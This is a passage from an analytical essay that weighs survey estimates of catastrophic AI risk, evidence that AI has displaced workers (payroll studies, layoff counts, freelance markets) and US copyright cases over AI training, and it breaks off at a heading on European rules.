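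*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey was almost certainly the one Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 39.2% of respondents to the Cybernews survey wanted slower development and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century.

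The Cybernews survey had only 103 participants. Even if they had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the survey can't establish that a majority of AI researchers want a slowdown. In the much larger AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34% said faster progress would. Opinion may have changed since then, but the two surveys also asked different questions of different samples.

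| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI | None | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2050 | Median 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
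| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Cybernews respondents, October 2026 | AI catastrophe | This century | At least 10%, according to over four in ten |
| Nordic researchers | Extinction or comparable loss of control through AI | Before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80% |
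| Hinton | AI catastrophe | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in the popular forecast, each estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. Both sets of inputs below are illustrative, though 40% and 60% are both within the range that informed people give for human-level AI by 2040.

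| Step | Lower inputs | Higher inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2040 | 40% | 60% |
| Then runaway improvement | 30% | 50% |
| Then lost control | 30% | 50% |
| Then catastrophe | 50% | 75% |
| All four | 1.8% | 11.3% |

Two people with these views would differ by only 20 or 25 percentage points on any single step. But their results differ by a factor of about six, because each higher input is 1.5 to 1.67 times the lower one and the ratios multiply. The result is also sensitive to each input. Replacing the first figure in the lower column with 22%, the probability of AGI by 2040 implied by LEAP's answers, lowers the result to 1%.

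It is easy to make the product too small by using an overall probability where a conditional one belongs. With the higher inputs, the chance that AI arrives, runs away and escapes control is 60% × 50% × 50%, or 15%. Someone who thinks this is the only way to lose control will correctly put the overall chance of losing control at 15%. But if she enters 15% in the third row instead of 50%, she counts the first two steps twice, and her final result falls from 11.3% to 3.4%.

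Dividing the story into more steps can similarly lower the estimate. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, and people who hesitate to say 99% about anything will get a low answer for almost any story told in enough detail.

#### What the chain leaves out

Critics object that such calculations understate the total risk because they cover only one route to disaster. A chain like the one above leaves out late arrival, loss of control without self-improvement, and deliberate misuse.

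The lower inputs can show how much this matters. They divide the future into four possibilities, one per row, and the chain counts catastrophes only in the last. The chances of catastrophe in the other three are again illustrative.

| Possibility | Probability | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI by 2040 | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Human-level AI by 2040 but no runaway | 28% | 5% | 1.4% |
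| Runaway, but people keep control | 8.4% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Runaway and lost control | 3.6% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.8% |

The total is more than two and a half times the chain's 1.8%, even though the added routes are fairly unlikely. Published estimates can differ in the same way. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate covers only one type of scenario and only the years before 2070, so it is naturally lower than an estimate that covers everything.

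The objection is correct whenever someone presents the probability of one chain of events as the total risk. But it doesn't show that the total risk is high, because the probabilities of the other routes to catastrophe are also guesses.

### The case against using these numbers

The people who give these estimates are not a random sample. Those who attend a summit on existential risk mostly already think the subject deserves their time, so their median of 25% partly reflects who was invited. Researchers who think the risk is negligible also have less reason to give an estimate. AI Impacts reduces this bias by describing its survey to researchers in neutral terms, but it can't rule the bias out because only 10% of them replied.

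How a question is framed may also influence the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that AI Impacts frames its question around extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the wording as "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk.

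That result is compatible with the AI Impacts median, since a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about the disinformation she sees every day. But it suggests that many of the AI Impacts respondents rarely think about extinction until asked, and an answer made up on the spot deserves less weight than a considered one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can base a probability on past frequencies or on a well-tested theory, such as the laws of motion that predict an asteroid's path. There are no past cases to count, and nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor see no good reason for a government to rely on.

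Forecasters can't learn from their mistakes about human extinction. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about ten of them, people have reason to trust her next 10% forecast. But suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 25%. Both expect humanity to survive, so survival would favour the lower estimate by only 99 to 75, which is weak evidence after more than seventy years of waiting. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. LEAP can score its panelists on nearer questions, such as how AI will perform on a test by December, but skill at those may not carry over to extinction.

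Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers and got an answer close to the researchers' median. The models' training data probably included published polls, so their answers add no independent evidence. Human respondents also read about those polls, and some may be repeating a number they have heard.

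Breakthrough Journal's essay objects to the apparent precision of such figures. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, spent much of their careers on disputes over climate change and nuclear power. They want people to examine how a particular disaster would happen, because they think new risks usually resemble old ones and have readily available remedies. For example, the RAND study found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases, and the writers ask why a system able to take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

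They are right that 18.3% is too precise. The decimal comes from averaging rough guesses, and no respondent knows the risk to a tenth of a percentage point. Their question about warheads also tests the RAND study better than another survey would. But anyone who examines a pathway in detail still has to judge how likely it is.

### What follows from having no reliable number

A government that declines to estimate the risk must still decide whether to require safety tests or limit the training of new models, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small enough. Stating an estimate, such as 2%, at least lets others see and challenge the assumption. Grace and colleagues defend their survey on similar grounds, arguing that there is no established way to make such judgements well, so people have to combine several noisy methods.

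How much the uncertainty matters depends on the drawbacks of the precaution. Suppose a disaster would kill 800 million people, and a measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. If the probability is 10%, the measure saves 8 million lives on average. If it is 0.1%, the measure saves 80,000. Better monitoring of AI test environments would be worthwhile in either case. A decades-long ban on advanced AI could deprive the world of new medicines and a great deal of wealth, and whether it was worthwhile could easily depend on which probability was closer to the truth.

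Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the extinction risk is negligible, which would include the monitoring but not the ban. Yampolskiy wants nobody to build superhuman machines, and to justify that he has to show more than a nonzero risk. The surveys aren't enough, since their respondents are guessing too, so his case depends on his argument that control is impossible.

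## Job losses caused by AI

The argument that concern about uncontrollable AI distracts from present harms assumes those harms are real, and lost jobs are one of its main examples. AI displaces a worker when it takes over work that an employer or client would otherwise have paid that person to do. Displacement is hard to prove because nobody can observe what employers would have done without AI.

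People often cite evidence of something else as evidence of displacement. A job is exposed to AI if AI could do many of its tasks or speed them up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Employers can also hire fewer people without dismissing anyone, blame AI for layoffs that they would have made anyway, or keep their workers and pay them less. A translator who now corrects machine translations at half her old rate still has a job, but a worse one. Each of these needs its own data:

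| What researchers want to know | Usual data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Ratings of tasks, or records of what people ask AI to do | Doesn't show that anyone lost work |
| Slower hiring | Payroll records and job advertisements | Employers may have other reasons to hire less |
| Layoffs that employers blame on AI | Company announcements | Employers choose which reason to give |
| Worse pay or conditions | Wage records and freelancers' earnings | Misses people who have left the trade |
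| Displacement | Comparisons of similar workers, some of whom compete with AI | Similar workers are hard to find |

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The records include each worker's age and job title, so they can reveal changes in groups too small for ordinary surveys to measure well.

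The economists measured exposure mainly by using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared employment in the two most exposed groups with employment in the other three from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If the first group had kept pace with the second, its employment would also be at 110% of the starting level, but it is at 89%. The shortfall is therefore:

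1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The 19% is therefore the size of the gap, not a fall in employment in these jobs. The gap's growth is also easy to misread. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) compares the 19% with a figure of 13% from the year before, but the 13% was calculated differently. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

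The gap also doesn't measure how many jobs have disappeared. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations. By June 2026, this age group had about six fewer jobs in those occupations and about four more in others, so its total employment had fallen by only 2%. A graduate who became a waiter after failing to find work as a programmer would have widened the gap by both lowering employment in the more exposed occupations and raising it in the others.

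Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

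The economists also used records of how people use Claude. In some occupations people mostly hand whole tasks to the model, while in others they mostly use it as an assistant. When the economists considered both kinds of use together, only handing over tasks was associated with a clear decline in young workers' employment. This is one of the better reasons to suspect AI, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office work would follow this pattern. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the gap.

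### How much of the gap AI explains

Remote work could produce much the same pattern. A beginner who rarely meets her colleagues is harder to train, so employers may prefer people who already know the job. The occupations that suit remote work are mostly the ones that AI can help with, so researchers who look only at AI may mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI.

In *The broken ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on the share of juniors among new hires, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, AI and remote work predicted the decline in that share about equally well. In each case, by 2025 the share had fallen by about five percentage points more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. When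 they estimated both effects together, the remote work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment and pointed to remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data and reached a different result from Lambert and Schindler. Among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only to 15 points. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler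 relied on online professional profiles and job advertisements. Payroll records show more reliably who has a job, but they cover one country and far fewer hires.

Jobs such as bank teller and receptionist, which can't be done from home but involve much work that AI can do, are the most useful for separating the effects of AI from those of remote work. Among jobs that can't be done from home, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found slower growth for young workers in the occupations more exposed to AI, which remote work can't easily explain. But few of these jobs are highly exposed to AI, so the evidence comes from a small number of occupations.

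The timing makes it hard to blame AI alone for the relative decline in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Companies also adopted AI gradually. In a Census Bureau survey, only 3.7% of American firms reported using it in September 2023, as Employ America's *Don’t blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put the figure at 22% in August 2026. These percentages don't rule out an early effect, because they count firms, and employees may use a chatbot that their employer hasn't adopted. The 22% figure doesn't show displacement either, since a shop that uses AI to write its advertisements may not have replaced anyone.

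AI may have prolonged the decline in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, but it can't have started it. Their employment in these occupations boomed during the pandemic relative to the least exposed ones, and had already fallen back to roughly where it was before the boom by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It then fell by about another 17 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, which the end of the boom alone wouldn't explain.

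Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the case for blaming AI is flawed, and their work drew attention to another possible cause, the rise in American interest rates that began in March 2022. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their result hardly changed. The sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on office work. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so higher rates are unlikely to be the main cause.

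Adjusting for education reduces the estimate far more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference falls to 9 points. In a second sample, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Which figure is better depends on why occupations with many graduates did badly. If AI is especially good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt new graduates, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

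The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the national pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey. The 2-point decline is within the survey's margin of error. But in professional, information and financial services, the two estimates are close, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where changes in how the bureau weights its survey may have distorted the comparison.

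Other economists have compared companies instead of occupations. Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning compared nearly 2,900 start-ups from Y Combinator, a programme that funds new companies, with other American start-ups, as Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* reports. Entry-level employees made up 19% of the workforce at companies built around AI and 30% at the others. Adjusting for the companies' ages and industries reduced the gap to about four percentage points. Even this gap may not mean fewer junior jobs overall, because AI could make it cheaper to start companies.

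On this evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs. Nobody has shown how much of the decline it caused, and remote work may well have caused more of it than AI did.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The figures that seem to measure job losses from AI most directly come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps people find work after a layoff. It adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. In the first half of 2026, employers blamed AI for 101,743 of 443,604 cuts (about 23%), more than any other cause, according to Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). That is almost double the 54,694 cuts blamed on AI that ConsumerAffairs' *Here's why it's so hard to find a job* (2025) gives for January to November 2025.

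The share of US job cuts that employers attribute to AI swings widely from month to month. CME Group (2026) lists 38,579 AI-related cuts in May, 40% of that month's total. Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71% e atingem maior nível* (2026) reports that employers then rarely mentioned AI for three months, before blaming it for 28% of cuts in November. By October, economic conditions had overtaken AI as the main reason for the year's cuts, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026). AI's ability to do people's work can't have risen and fallen like this. A few large announcements probably explain some of the swings, and changes in what employers find convenient to say may explain others.

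In the November figures, consumer-goods manufacturers and insurers had joined technology companies in blaming AI for job cuts. Andy Challenger, the company's chief revenue officer, said they were linking it to long-term plans for how they would do their work. These are still only plans, and the count does not measure whether AI ends up doing the jobs.

Employers can have good reasons to blame job cuts on AI, which may impress investors, rather than on poor sales, which will worry them. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reports that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced a move from footwear to AI.

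Some technology companies also cut staff to pay for AI. Challenger said the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. The industry's spending has harmed the people who lost these jobs, but AI has not displaced them, because it has not taken over their work.

Even taken at face value, the AI-related cuts of the first half of 2026 came to less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. Employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The drop looks larger because the 2025 total included almost 300,000 cuts linked to the federal government's Department of Government Efficiency.

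### Why national figures can look normal

American unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026). New weekly claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, and unemployment fell partly because the workforce had shrunk, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with mass displacement of workers by AI.

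They are much easier to reconcile with a large loss in a small group. As an illustration, take a country with 100 million jobs, of which young workers in exposed occupations hold 1.5%. If their employment is 19% lower than it would have been without AI, the loss as a share of all jobs is:

1.5% × 19% ≈ 0.3%

This is about 285,000 jobs. If everyone affected were looking for work, an unemployment rate of 4.0% would rise to about 4.3%. If half of them found other jobs or went back to college, the rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. The group would still have almost one-fifth fewer jobs.

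The 1.5% is an assumption and may be too low. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them had exposed jobs in November 2022, so young workers in exposed jobs could have been as much as 5.7% of the sample. At that share, a true 19% loss would be about 1.1% of all jobs. The sample overrepresents exposed jobs, so the national figure is probably lower.

Recent graduates are having a harder time finding work than the national unemployment rate suggests. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Their underemployment rate, normally the share working in jobs that don't require a degree, was 42%. But Employ America points out that recent graduates' position had been getting worse for years before companies widely adopted generative AI, so a high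 rate alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) argues that AI is probably not driving the weak job market, because unemployment has risen among young workers both with and without degrees. This isn't a good argument, because AI also threatens workers without degrees, including many bookkeeping clerks and customer service staff.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used a national household survey and found that the decline in employment in occupations more exposed to AI fell on young workers without degrees. The number of graduates in those occupations rose, although their unemployment rate there also rose by about half a percentage point. Those who stayed in work earned roughly 2.6% more an hour. Public discussion of AI and jobs may therefore pay too much attention to graduates and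 too little to other young people.

The California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, tracks layoffs more directly by matching unemployment claims with the AI exposure of each claimant's last occupation. Its *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows no statewide surge in AI-related layoffs in claims up to May 2026. But claims increased among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, and they rose sharply among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The October figures again stayed within their recent range.

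The tracker can't show whether AI caused any particular layoff. It also leaves out the self-employed and most people who never got a first job, who have no earnings to base a claim on. These omissions matter because the evidence that AI is reducing work is strongest for slower hiring and lost freelance work.

### Freelancers and other countries

The evidence of displacement is clearer for freelance writing and translation than for office jobs, because a client can switch from a person to a chatbot immediately, without dismissing anyone. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of an online labour platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Earnings fell more than the number of jobs, so the remaining work probably paid less or went to other people.

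Another study they cite found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. A general slump in freelance work can't easily explain both changes. Remote work is an unlikely explanation too, because people on such platforms already worked remotely. The evidence is strong because it is so direct, though the losses in the first study were modest and the models of the time were much weaker than those of 2026.

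Evidence that AI has lowered employees' pay is weaker. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than others, but found no consistent negative effect of AI exposure, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). In the ADP records, too, AI exposure made little difference to changes in base pay. Employees usually have fixed salaries, while freelancers negotiate a price for each job, so falling demand can reduce a freelancer's income much faster.

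Outside the United States, national job figures also look less worrying than those for particular groups. Bengio and colleagues report that a Danish study found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, while a British one found that companies with high AI exposure had slowed hiring, especially for junior positions. In the euro area, unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 was 15.1% in early 2026, 0.6 percentage points above its 2023 average. According to *The Capability Transfer*, the European Central Bank blames most of this weakness on a cooling economy and a long-standing skills mismatch, and cautions that nobody can yet attribute the pattern to AI or remote work specifically.

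### What governments have done

Governments have so far done more to measure job losses from AI than to prevent them. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) describes the tracker as a way to notice job losses early and connect workers with support. In September 2026 California also banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone.

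That ban protects workers from careless or unfair automated decisions, but it does little about displacement, because a manager can still decide to replace a whole department with software. It also doesn't help young people who were never hired.

The right remedy for slow hiring depends on its cause. If remote work is the cause, employers can reorganise hybrid work around training and mentoring, as University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* (2026) suggests. Better mentoring won't bring back jobs whose tasks AI now does more cheaply, so retraining or income support would make more sense for people who lose those jobs. Governments need better records of which workplaces use AI, and for what, before they can tell how much retraining and income support to provide.

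### How far the premise holds

Some people have already lost work to AI, so job loss is one of its present harms. The evidence is clearest for freelance writers and translators. Young people in office jobs exposed to AI have probably lost work to it too, though remote work may explain more of their losses. The evidence doesn't support the claim that AI has caused mass unemployment. People might lose political influence if most people's work became unnecessary, but that is still a concern about the future.

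Slower hiring is a stronger basis for the premise than layoffs, the example in Rao's 2023 article. Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post that he worries about a labour market that maintains overall employment while "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers". This harm is hard to prove in individual cases. A laid-off worker can at least ask her employer why, but an applicant who gets no reply can't know whether the reason was AI, remote work or a stronger candidate.

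## Copyright and the training of AI

Rao also lists copyright infringement among the present harms. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. It protects particular words, images and sounds, but not facts, ideas or a general style. Anyone who copies, adapts or distributes a work without permission infringes, unless a legal exception applies. AI developers copy works at several stages and for different reasons, so a court can find that a company infringed at one stage but not at another.

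### Where infringement can occur

A developer might infringe the copyright in a novel in four ways:

- Acquisition: the developer downloads the novel from a pirate site instead of buying it.
- Copying for training: the developer makes a cleaned copy, converts it into numbered word fragments and copies those again and again while the model trains.
- Storage in the model: training fixes long passages so firmly that the model can recite them, in which case the model arguably contains a copy.
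- Output: the model gives a user text that closely resembles the novel.

An output can also copy a work that the developer never used for training. Many chatbots search the web while answering and may repeat large parts of the pages they fetch. Some lawyers who defend training think this practice, called retrieval, is much harder to justify.

### The American fair-use test

The United States has no special copyright exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence for which Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors:

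1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the copier. A "transformative" use, one that gives the work a new purpose, counts in the copier's favour.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than factual writing, and unpublished works more than published ones.
3. The amount used. Judges ask whether the copier took a reasonable amount for the purpose.
4. The effect on the market. A copy that people buy or read instead of the original counts heavily against fair use.

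Judges weigh the fair use factors together without a formula. The first and fourth are usually decisive, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on each use of the books separately in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

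Alsup held that training Claude on the books was fair use. He called the purpose "exceedingly transformative" because Anthropic used the books to build a system that writes new text. The second fair-use factor favoured the authors, since Anthropic had chosen their books for the quality of the writing. The company had copied whole books, but it needed a huge amount of text and showed none of the authors' text to the public. He also found no market harm of the kind that copyright law prevents.

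Scanning the purchased books was fair use on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic already owned, and Anthropic didn't share the files outside the company.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use and that all four factors counted against it. Anthropic had kept the books permanently, including ones it had decided not to use for training. Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating books it could have bought, even if it immediately used them for training and then deleted them, but he did not base his ruling on that view.

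The authors never claimed that Claude had given users infringing text, and Anthropic ran software that filtered the model's output. Alsup said that they would have "a different case" if Claude had done so. The law professor Edward Lee (2025) agreed with the ruling in Senate testimony but thought that even the training might be unfair if a model routinely reproduced the works it was trained on.

#### The settlement

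Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated copies and agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026), which gives:

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,000 ≈ $3,112 per book

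The Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) puts the lawyers' fees at $101.6 million. Subtracting them from the settlement leaves about $2,901 per book, before other costs and any adjustment for unclaimed books. An author who splits the payment equally with a publisher would get about $1,450.

American law allows a court to award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion. The settlement is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Some authors objected that it was too small, but Martínez-Olguín thought they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial. About 350 authors opted out, and some have brought their own suits.

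The settlement doesn't show that training infringes copyright, because Anthropic paid to settle claims about acquiring and keeping pirated books. After the approval, the company's deputy general counsel said that Alsup's ruling that training on books is fair use "remains the law today", according to Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. But Alsup was a trial judge, so his ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed his reasoning because the case settled.

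### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case. Thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, had sued because Meta downloaded their books from pirate libraries and trained its Llama models on them. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but he thought authors in other cases might well win.

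His reason was market dilution. A model might generate so many competing books that people buy fewer human-written ones, even if none of the new books copies an old one. The plaintiffs had hardly argued this and had no meaningful evidence for it. Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that a court must decide on the evidence the parties present, not on its general understanding of AI. He therefore ruled only on the case these thirteen authors had made.

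The authors in Alsup's court had made a similar argument about competing works. He answered that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competition. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because a schoolchild can't quickly produce huge numbers of books.

The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and excused them as well. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them. So the finding that Anthropic's pirated library was illegal, which is the best-established finding against an AI company, depends partly on what Anthropic did with the library.

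The US Justice Department rejects the theory of market dilution. Sag, a law professor who generally favours fair use for training, points out that Chhabria's remarks on the theory were not necessary to his decision. The remarks are therefore weak precedent, though their reasoning could still be right.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. The case involved a legal search tool that Ross Intelligence had built to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. After Thomson Reuters refused to license its material, Ross trained its tool on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had written using thousands of headnotes.

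The court ruled against Ross. It found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross's tool and Westlaw both help lawyers find relevant law. Ross could have trained on the judgments, which are free to copy, but used the headnotes because that was easier. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court also found that Ross had harmed the markets for legal research and for licensing headnotes as training data.

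The finding about licensing contradicts Alsup's view, which accepted that a market for training licences could develop but held that authors had no right to profit from it. Both positions may be circular, because a lost licence fee is a harm only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. Evidence that companies pay for licences helps the copyright owners somewhat. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* quotes David Buttle, the founder of a licensing coalition for publishers, as saying that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed deals with publishers. But a company may also pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get convenient access.

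Ross's tool only found existing passages. The Third Circuit expressly distinguished it from generative AI, and National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* (2026) quotes the court as calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The case now returns to Delaware for a trial on damages and other issues.

### The New York Times and the authors against OpenAI

The largest American dispute is still undecided. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined these and similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. They had finished their written arguments by 24 November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), but Stein had not yet scheduled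 a hearing.

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers call this training unlicensed copying that produces rival products. Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, including film unions and publishers on one side and library associations and technology companies on the other.

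An expert for OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million, so verbatim copying seems rare, but a service that handled a billion chats would still produce about 1,200 cases at that rate. The figure comes from one party's expert and excludes close paraphrases, which may also infringe.

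The publishers have better evidence that chatbots replace visits to their websites. Microsoft recorded that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the sites of The New York Times and the Daily News 83% to 93% less often than users of its Bing search engine. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive". These extracts may lack context, because the publishers' lawyers chose them from the companies' files, but the measured difference in clicks is hard to dismiss.

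The fall in clicks is mostly relevant to how chatbots answer questions, not to how developers train them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein could rule the same way.

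Authors Guild (2026) says it asked Stein to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books and trading them with each other, as well as by training on them. In October 2025, Stein held that a jury could find some of ChatGPT's outputs too similar to the authors' works, according to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Authors' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI Advance*. His examples involved George R. R. Martin's fantasy series.

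The US government supports OpenAI on training. The Justice Department wrote that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. The Times replied that the administration was siding with a few trillion-dollar companies against the people whose work those companies had stolen. Stein doesn't have to follow the government's view. Some of the government's reasons, such as national security, have little to do with whether chatbots replace newspapers.

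### The European rules

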